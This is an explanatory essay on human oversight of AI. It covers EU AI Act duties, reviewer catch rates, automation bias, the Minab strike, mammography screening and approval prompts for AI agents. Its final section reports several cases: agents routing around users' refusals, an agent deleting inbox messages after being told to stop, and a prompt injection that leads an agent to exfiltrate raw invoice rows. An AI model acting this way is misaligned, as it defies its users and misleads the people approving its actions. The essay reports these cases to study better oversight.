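If she finds that 8 of the 80 in her sample deserved an interview, she can still estimate that the cut-off has wrongly excluded about 160 of the 1,600, and lower it before any rejection goes out. That could help more people than skimming every file, especially as reviewers often miss errors. Reading all 1,600 at three minutes each would take 80 hours. But lowering the cut-off to 55 doesn't help an applicant who was wrongly scored 41, and no one has looked at her answers. Under the rules, she has a claim to individual attention that good average accuracy doesn't satisfy.

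In Britain, an employer that can't spare the 80 hours can admit that the software decides and have a person review the cases of applicants who object. For many applicants this would be better than a hurried glance at every application, because a reviewer who handles only contested cases has time to read them. It works only if rejected applicants learn that a score decided their case, and an employer that describes its tool as decision support has no reason to tell them.

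## The duty to build and staff AI systems for oversight

The recruiter who opened one file in twenty could take her employer outside Article 22 of the GDPR by reading the rest carefully. But the EU's AI Act classes software for screening job applicants as high-risk because of its purpose, however carefully she reads. Article 14 of the Act requires the company that makes the software to design it so that people can oversee it. A screening tool that gives nobody a way to overrule its scores breaches the Act even if every score so far has been right, and one wrong rejection doesn't prove a breach.

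High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is AI in regulated products such as medical devices, where a failure could injure someone. The second is AI used in eight areas, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the second group. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes draft European Commission guidelines under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Systems that pose no significant risk can qualify for an exemption, but according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, human oversight alone isn't enough to qualify.

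### Five abilities

The Act calls the maker of a system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies. The EDPS describes a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. A driver who knew of this weakness would have had a reason to watch the road more closely in such light. But the EDPS adds that knowing the limits isn't enough, and that systems also need safeguards to stop them from operating beyond those limits.

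Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is the weakest of the five requirements, because a person can be aware of the bias and still give in to it.

Overseers also need to interpret the system's output correctly. Police and judges in the Basque Country use a tool called EPV-R to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner, and the EDPS reports that they often lacked the training to interpret its results. A judge who reads "high risk" needs to know whether that means one case in two or one in twenty. Explanations from the system can help, but a simple and plausible explanation can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

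The fourth ability is to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. For example, a loan officer can disregard a score before deciding, but if the system has already sent a refusal, she needs a way to reverse it.

Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". A program that ranks job applicants is easy to stop, but operators of one that balances an electricity grid must first transfer its work to something else, because stopping it abruptly could cause an accident.

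None of the five requires a person to approve each output. A system that decides thousands of cases a day could satisfy Article 14 if a competent person can understand what it does, correct individual results and stop it, although Article 22 might still restrict those decisions.

### Two people to confirm a face

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of names. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Action therefore requires human approval, whereas the five abilities mostly let an overseer stop a system that can otherwise proceed without it.

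The word "separately" matters because a second review catches more errors when it is independent of the first. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false match in 25. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and follows it, both will still confirm one in five, so the second review adds no protection.

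The two-person rule doesn't apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. When police search recorded footage for a suspect, Article 26 still forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output, and it generally requires authorisation from a judge or a similar authority within 48 hours.

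### What the deployer owes, and who checks

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, give them the necessary support, and use the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that following those instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

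Deployers often misunderstand this division. In the IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a consultant who prepares companies for the Act describes a common belief that compliance is "the vendor's job".

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Among systems in the eight listed areas, the EU currently designates outside assessors only for biometric ones, so a company that makes hiring or credit software does its own assessment.

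After the sale, national market surveillance authorities supervise most providers and deployers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, makes the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for supervising many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as a chatbot company's own hiring assistant. An unrelated employer that uses the assistant remains under national supervision. If the employer's reviewer fails to stop a bad rejection, the AI Office may have to examine the software and the national authority the staffing.

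Neither article specifies a catch rate or an acceptable number of errors, so regulators will have to rely largely on documents and logs. The following could help show a breach.

| Duty | Who owes it | Possible evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Explain limits and outputs | Provider | Instructions that omit a weakness found in the provider's own tests |
| Make override and stopping possible | Provider | No means of rejecting a score, or a stop that leaves equipment unsafe |
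| Assign competent people with authority | Deployer | No training records, or a manager's order not to override |
| Follow the instructions | Deployer | Logs of ten-second reviews where the instructions call for a full reading |
| Keep automatic logs for at least six months | Deployer, for logs it controls | Missing or deleted logs |

Testing the reviewers would give better evidence. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment for EU institutions, suggests measuring how many errors operators detect and how often they override the system. It also suggests capping each operator's workload per shift, letting operators halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, and planting errors to see whether they notice. Planted errors are especially useful because the organisation already knows the right answers. The EDPS says the checklist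 isn't a formal compliance tool, but EU institutions have good reason to use it because the EDPS supervises them under the Act.

### Dates, standards and guidance

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the eight listed areas and a year later for regulated products. In the amending regulation, legislators moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready. The regulation became law shortly before the first duties were due to start, with publication in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The proposed changes to Article 22 belong to a separate law.

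Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold even one copy of a hiring tool before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same model without complying until it significantly changes the design. The exemption covers "operators", which includes deployers, so an employer that buys the old model in 2029 would seem to have no duties under Article 26 either. Providers therefore have an incentive to launch before December 2027 and then argue that later updates are minor. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

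The amendments also weakened a training duty that has applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but they now have to take measures to support its development.

A provider that follows a harmonised standard listed in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) suggests that the draft is more practical than Article 14, with clauses on reaction times, overload, testing for automation bias, and the independence of the people who review biometric matches. Another clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It could become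 a narrow exception, or it could give providers an easy excuse for leaving out oversight.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up their work on AI by skipping the final vote on a draft if the public enquiry goes well. They will then address comments from the enquiry in the next version. If they do this with the oversight standard, providers could gain the presumption of conformity from a text with known, uncorrected faults. The European Ombudsman has also criticised the drafting process for lack of openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a notice dated 27 November.

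The Commission's draft guidance of 19 May 2026 covers only which systems are high-risk. In it, the Commission promised to issue guidelines on the duties themselves later. The amended Act extends that future guidance to Article 26, so it should eventually cover staffing. Until then, organisations can look to national documents such as the guideline on Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

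### Can a provider design for someone else's staff?

Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland's public employment offices sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category but rarely felt free to. The EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to make a change. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. A better screen might have helped advisers judge the algorithm's output, but it would not have given them more time or stopped managers from discouraging changes.

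Article 26 addresses that part of the problem by requiring deployers to give reviewers authority and support. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. A provider can narrow this freedom through its instructions, for example by limiting each reviewer to forty files a day, and could even make the software enforce the limit. However, a provider that demands more reviewers may lose the sale to one that demands fewer. A standard that set a minimum for everyone would help the more careful provider.

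The EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight adopts four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues. The operator needs a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing the risk. Article 14 covers the first two fairly well and Article 26 covers much of the third, but neither mentions intentions.

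This omission matters because a reviewer may be competent, trained and fully authorised to overrule the system, and still not want to when its errors suit her employer. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax and welfare records and sent people demands for money they often didn't owe. Employees were supposed to review the notices, but management rewarded volume, and many notices went out without a proper check. The EDPS also cites an experiment by the Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They were no more inclined to follow a system designed to be fair than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

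The paper disclaims any legal interpretation, so it doesn't show that the Act is defective. Some academic lawyers do criticise the law. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) had already argued that both laws neglect the quality of oversight and overseers' place in an organisation's governance. Article 26 partly addresses this criticism by requiring overseers to have competence and authority, but it doesn't specify how much of either is enough, or whom an overseer should turn to when her manager disagrees.

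Awareness of automation bias is an even weaker safeguard. A reviewer who has been warned that she may trust the system too much still doesn't know which of its outputs are wrong. The EDPS cites research in which even experienced radiologists became less accurate when an AI system gave them wrong suggestions, and it wants interfaces that encourage critical thinking. A provider might, for instance, hide the system's score until the reviewer has recorded her own view. The general rule in Article 14 could support a demand for such interfaces, because it says people must be able to oversee the system "effectively". A provider that only adds a paragraph about bias to its manual may meet the awareness requirement but not the general rule.

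Human oversight shouldn't be expected to fix every fault in a system. The EDPS says in its checklist that an organisation shouldn't deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. A provider that complies with Article 14 must still meet the Act's other requirements, including accuracy.

### Agents without a fixed purpose

Article 14 depends on a system's intended purpose. The provider of a hiring tool can test it on job applications and describe where it goes wrong. A general AI agent may be used both to book flights and to rank job applicants, so its provider doesn't know which of the agent's weaknesses will matter.

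The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify the agent by how its provider presents it. The agent would count as high-risk if its instructions, contracts and marketing describe it as broadly useful and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertisements show the agent sorting CVs. Splitting the work among several components may not avoid the high-risk classification either. According to Cuatrecasas, the exemption for systems without significant risk won't apply to a component of a larger system, including an agentic one, whose joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual.

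A provider that clearly and consistently excludes hiring from its agent's intended uses can keep the agent out of the high-risk class. An employer that uses the agent to sift CVs anyway changes its intended purpose and can become the provider of a high-risk system. The employer would then have to meet the Article 14 duties for software it didn't build and can't retrain. It could still, for example, restrict which files the agent can open, keep logs, and block rejections until a recruiter releases them, but explaining the limits of the underlying model would be much harder.

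Of the five abilities, the stop button suits agents best, because a person can interrupt an agent between actions. But a safe state is hard to define when the agent has already emailed half of the applicants. The power to reverse is also limited, since the employer can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't recall a rejection email once the applicant has read it. Because Article 14 applies to the system as a whole, it doesn't specify which of an agent's actions should wait for a person's approval.

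## How often human reviewers catch errors

An employer that trains its reviewers, gives them authority and keeps every log the AI Act requires may still not know how many bad outputs they approve. To find out, it must measure their catch rate, the share of wrong or harmful outputs they stop. This is harder than counting rejections, because someone has to determine which approved outputs were wrong.

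### What a catch rate of 30 per cent means

Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 replies a day to customers of an online pharmacy, and 20 of those replies contain advice that could hurt someone. A pharmacist reads every draft before it goes out. She stops 30 per cent of the harmful drafts and 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

The pharmacist therefore stops 6 harmful drafts and lets 14 through. She also blocks about 10 of the 980 sound ones, so most of her objections are wrong. Her review may still be worthwhile, since a blocked reply delays a customer but a wrong dose could put him in hospital. But a customer who reads that a pharmacist checks every reply is unlikely to guess that she misses most of the harmful ones.

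The pharmacist's approval rate is about 98.4 per cent. A perfect reviewer would approve 98 per cent. Someone who blocked 16 drafts at random, without reading any, would have the same approval rate as the pharmacist but would stop, on average, a third of one harmful draft. So a high approval rate alone doesn't show how well a reviewer catches errors. It is informative only if the pharmacy knows roughly how many drafts are harmful. If 20 of the 1,000 are, anyone who approves 995 must have missed at least 15.

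An eight-hour day gives her about 29 seconds for each of 1,000 drafts. The table shows what might happen if the pharmacy gave her fewer or more drafts, with 2 per cent of them still harmful. The catch rates of 60 and 5 per cent are illustrative guesses.

| Drafts a day | Time for each | Catch rate | Harmful drafts stopped | Harmful drafts sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Almost 5 minutes | 60% | About 1 | About 1 |
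| 1,000 | 29 seconds | 30% | 6 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3 seconds | 5% | 10 | 190 |

A manager who counted only the harmful drafts she stopped would conclude that she did her best work on the busiest day.

Suppose the developer improves the system so that only 2 drafts in 1,000 are harmful. At her original rates, the pharmacist stops a harmful draft about every two days, and about 17 of every 18 drafts she blocks are sound. She has little reason to expect an error in the next draft, and her colleagues have more reason to complain about her objections. Customers are still much safer, because fewer than two harmful replies a day reach them. She would have had to stop 93 per cent of the harmful drafts to achieve that with the old system.

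The pharmacy could estimate her catch rate by planting errors, as the EDPS suggests. If she stops 15 of 50, the estimate is 30 per cent, but with so few planted errors the true rate could plausibly be from about 19 to 44 per cent. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who spots every misplaced decimal point may still miss a dangerous combination of two medicines.

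### What a reviewer needs

The pharmacist is most useful when she has information the system lacked, such as a list of the customer's other medicines. A separate source, such as the manufacturer's leaflet, also helps. If she has neither to compare the draft with, she can catch only contradictions and nonsense, and a fluent reply based on a wrong record will look right to her.

Reviewers also need time, and a process that doesn't penalise them for using it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort. A company can therefore lower its reviewers' catch rate by using a form that requires a written reason for rejections but not for approvals.

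Non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often than their seniors do, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Reviewers may also lose skill as they come to rely on a system. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, includes a study of colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations before AI became routine and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients. But if the doctors did lose skill through routine use of AI, such use gradually makes people less able to catch the AI's mistakes.

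Authority turns a detected error into a changed output, and Poland's employment advisers often lacked it in practice.

Finally, a reviewer needs to learn which of her past decisions were wrong. Sánchez describes a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that performed poorly when independent researchers tested it after hospitals had started using it. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would assign the higher risk to the patient with sepsis only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Doctors can recognise an alert that plainly contradicts a patient's condition, but a doctor who sees one alert at a time can't tell that the model is weak overall unless someone compares its alerts with what happened to the patients.

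### Automation bias

A reviewer who has the right information may still defer to the AI. Deference is sometimes reasonable. If 98 of every 100 drafts are sound and a pharmacist can't check the one on her screen, approving it is her best guess. Deference becomes automation bias if she approves the draft even though the leaflet on her desk gives a different dose.

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted scientific writing, separates errors of commission from errors of omission. A pharmacist reviewing an AI draft makes an error of commission if she accepts a wrong dose, and an error of omission if she doesn't notice that the draft lacks a warning about alcohol. Omissions are probably harder to catch in practice, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

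*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment that measured errors of commission among people at the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the public. Participants first made an identification themselves, then received an AI recommendation that they could follow or ignore. The paper counted automation bias when a participant gave up their own answer for a wrong one from the AI. The rate was 9.0 per cent in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other.

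Radiologists did far worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, and 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings among inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Experience helped, but the share among very experienced radiologists still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

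The two results aren't directly comparable, since the tasks and measures differ. One possible reason for the gap is that participants in the West Point study had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. Also, 30 per cent of the suggestions in the radiologists' experiment were deliberately wrong, and a more accurate system would mislead equally trusting readers less often. But people who rarely meet an error may stop looking for one. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments like the radiologists' as signals that need further testing, because they don't establish how large the effect is in ordinary clinical work.

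The results of studies on automation bias depend heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

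This is encouraging for a hospital that gives specialists time to think, but less so for an office that pays reviewers by the number of files they close, because their incentives resemble those of the crowd workers. The effect doesn't disappear even among health professionals. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

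Some of this deference may have little to do with machines. *Source-Dependent Deference* also summarises an earlier experiment in which participants received advice written by people, some of it labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made them significantly less accurate whichever label it carried. If people defer to advice in general, replacing the AI with a human colleague wouldn't solve the problem.

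### When the reviewer ignores good advice

Reviewers can also trust a system too little. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4, a language model much weaker than those of 2026. Doctors with access averaged 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent. Doctors with access evidently rejected, misunderstood or never asked for much of the information it could have provided.

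Giving doctors the last word would therefore have lowered the scores in that trial, compared with letting the model answer alone. This is a single study of written cases, which present information more neatly than real patients do. Still, to justify human review, a hospital has to show that its doctors improve on the model's own answers, not just that they are competent.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that diagnoses from a language model improved the performance of less experienced doctors, but not that of specialists. When the model's responses were biased, the less experienced doctors lost much of that improvement. The people who benefit most from a system may therefore be the least able to tell when it is wrong. This would be a problem for employers who buy AI so that they can hire cheaper, less experienced staff.

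The obvious remedies for automation bias have a mixed record. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce it. Training has limits too. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice misled doctors trained in AI literacy. A system can also withhold its answer when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), which tested clinicians, reports that this reduces the harm from automation bias but causes clinicians to miss more conditions (false negatives). A doctor may take a missing answer as a sign that nothing is wrong.

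Hiding the machine's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own looks more promising, but it makes every case take longer, and many organisations hoped to save time.

### Twenty seconds per target

Lavender, a database that the Israeli military used in Gaza, listed tens of thousands of Palestinian men whom an AI system had linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. +972 Magazine reported that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target. At that speed, one person could review 10,000 names in about 56 hours.

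The time an officer spends on each case doesn't measure how often officers catch errors. Twenty seconds could be enough to confirm a decision if other analysts had already spent hours examining the man's phone records and movements. If the 20 seconds were the whole check, the officer could do little more than read the recommendation, and would learn almost nothing beyond what the system already contained. The value of the review therefore depends on how much independent work went into each name before and after the officer saw it.

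Reviewers can spend even less time per case when they handle cases in batches, a concern ProPublica raised in its reporting on bulk claim denials at the US health insurer Cigna. A doctor who signs a hundred denials at once may know the rule that produced them but nothing about the patients. She could catch an error in the rule, but she couldn't identify a patient whose circumstances make the rule wrong for him.

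### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two US cruise missiles had hit the school, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

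The US military has said only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. In July, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published a letter complaining that Congress still hadn't received the Pentagon's investigation, and the Pentagon had not released it by late October. Most of what the public knows about the targeting therefore comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

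AI's role in the wider campaign is well established, but its role in this strike is less certain. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System software to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

Reports agree that the underlying error was an outdated record. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and American databases still listed it as a military site. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) describes how walls and separate entrances had since divided the school from the compound, and notes that the school had a playground. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst noted the changes in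 2019. The analyst's tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the record.

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error behind the deadly school strike in Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. Albergotti argued that AI might have prevented the strike, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

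Bloomberg's account, published in September, gave AI a larger role. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the internal review, said that Maven had recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day, and that some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. They also said that the system had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Pentagon officials stress that Maven doesn't select targets independently and that commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

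These accounts are compatible. Analysts could have left the record wrong, and Maven could then have passed it on faster than anyone could check it. The claim that staff trusted Maven too much remains an allegation, and so does any claim that a slower process would have saved the school. The Decoder also says that Claude, the Anthropic language model used inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reported that Claude doesn't create targets directly.

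David Petraeus, a retired US general, has said he believes a person made the final decision. Even if he is right, we learn little about how good the review was. A reviewer who checked the target against the database would have found that they matched, because both relied on the same mistake. She would have missed this kind of error every time, whether she spent 20 seconds or an hour checking. To catch it, she would have needed a recent photograph, a map or a colleague who knew the town.

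The military's civilian-harm teams helped commanders confirm that targets were military and drew up lists of sites not to strike, including schools. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by 90 per cent. According to Bloomberg's sources, no such specialist assessed the Minab site before the strike. The military also has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used it.

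After the strike, the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World reports that Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and that analysts get more publicly available information about civilian activity. These changes address the lack of independent evidence more directly than requiring another person's approval would. Maven still can't correct the official databases, so another analyst's note could get lost in the same way.

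Nobody outside the military can calculate how often its reviewers stop a bad target, and the military may not be able to either. When Airwars asked about a different strike for *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific attacks. Without records of AI use, the military can't compare the errors in AI-assisted strikes with those in others. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not ensure control as AI leaves people less time to intervene, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

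### The Swedish mammography trial

A large trial in Sweden shows that people can catch more cancers working with AI than without it. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

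In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, while those without it detected 73.8 per cent. The rest were interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result, either before the next screening or within two years. Per 1,000 women, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers and missed about 1.6, while screening without it found 5.0 and missed about 1.8.

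In each group, about 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm. False alarms outnumbered detected cancers by more than two to one, a worse ratio than the pharmacist's. Screening programmes can tolerate this because a woman who gets an alarm has further tests before any treatment. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading work fell by 44 per cent.

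The benefit is less certain than the headline figures suggest. The fall in interval cancers, from 93 to 82, could be due to chance. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group's total was higher. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced much later or never caused harm, and finding them would raise the detection rate without making the women healthier. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

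The trial compared two ways of organising the whole job and did not measure how often radiologists corrected the software, so the reasons for its success must partly be inferred. One reason is probably that a radiologist can look at the same mammogram as the software and form her own opinion, whereas an officer who approves a target from a database entry sees only someone else's conclusion.

The software also directed radiologists' attention to where it was most useful. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists in screening programmes as reading hundreds of images a week, most without any sign of cancer. In the Swedish trial, radiologists saved work by reading lower-risk images once instead of twice, while the riskiest images still had two readers. An employer that uses AI scores to skip human review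 of rejected applicants does the reverse, because it removes human attention from the people a mistake would hurt most.

A human reader still checked the images of women with low scores. When researchers later tested the version of the software used in the trial, it gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had detected. About one in eight scored lower, and a clinic that let the software clear lower-scoring images alone would have risked missing those cancers.

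Other screening trials protect the radiologist's independence more strictly. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score passed a set level, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI's result therefore couldn't lead a radiologist to dismiss a suspicion at the first reading. This design should limit automation bias, although it saves less work than the Swedish method because two people still read every mammogram.

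The task was also favourable, because radiologists and software were looking for one kind of thing in one kind of image. Sánchez found the best evidence for AI assistance in such bounded detection tasks. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, for example, real-time AI raised the share in whom doctors found adenomas from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. The doctors with GPT-4 gained almost nothing in open-ended diagnosis, where there is no single spot for the software to mark.

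Screening also produces feedback. Further tests show whether an alarm was right, and two years of follow-up reveal many of the cancers that everyone missed, which allowed the researchers to calculate a catch rate. Most employers never get this kind of feedback on hiring. An applicant whom the software wrongly rejects finds work somewhere else, and the reviewer who approved the rejection never learns that it was a mistake.

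## Approving the actions of AI agents

Someone who approves an AI agent's actions sees one step of a longer job, often without knowing what led up to it or what the agent will do next. By contrast, a pharmacist who checks a drafted reply can read everything the customer will receive.

Most of the evidence so far comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer. Claude Code is the best documented, largely because its maker, Anthropic, has published studies of how people use it.

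### From proposal to action

The language model at the centre of an agent only produces text. To send an email, it writes the name of a tool and details such as the recipient, message and attachment. A separate program checks this proposal against a set of permission rules before acting on it. A rule may allow a type of action, forbid it, or require the program to ask the user. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a prototype in which the program asks the user if no rule fits and follows the strictest rule if several do.

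When an action needs approval, the program shows the user a request. She can usually allow the action once, allow all similar actions from then on, or refuse. If she agrees, the program carries out the action and passes the result to the model, which proposes the next action.

When a user refuses to approve an action, the agent often tries another route to the same goal. This helps if the user objected only to that step, but they may have meant to rule out the whole approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview with a developer who had refused several requests from a coding agent. After a while the agent stopped asking and kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new method respected the refusals.

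Permission rules protect the user only if software enforces them. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete messages from her real inbox, even after she told it to stop. Her instruction was text for the model to read, and nothing forced the agent to wait for her approval.

### What the request shows and hides

Most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A developer might see "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but the request doesn't show the code in setup.py that the command would run.

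*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that poor user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

A clear description of an action can leave out the fact that makes it harmful. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions. It follows them and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, the agent may send email, and the file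 name is ordinary. The user has no reason to refuse unless she remembers, or can find out, where the contents of report.csv came from.

Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of approval request on 80 volunteers, each of whom made 12 decisions. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions. People who saw only a short description approved 55 per cent of these. Those who also saw the exact details, the original instructions and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5 per cent. A fourth version rearranged the same facts around a plain statement of the consequence, such as that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows". People who saw that version approved 24.2 per cent, though the difference from the log version could be due to chance.

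Most of the improvement therefore came from telling people more. But when the harm depended on a chain of steps, the group given the statement of consequences and the group given the log each approved 7 bad actions out of 30.

### Two hundred actions

If an agent takes 200 actions in an afternoon and asks its user to approve each one, the user spends 33 minutes on approvals at ten seconds per request. Ten seconds is realistic for a quick look, since people who had to approve every action in an experiment by Yan spent about eight seconds on each.

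More careful review takes much longer. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 39 seconds with the full log, so 200 requests would take 54 minutes with the description and over two hours with the log. The requests also arrive while the user is doing something else. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

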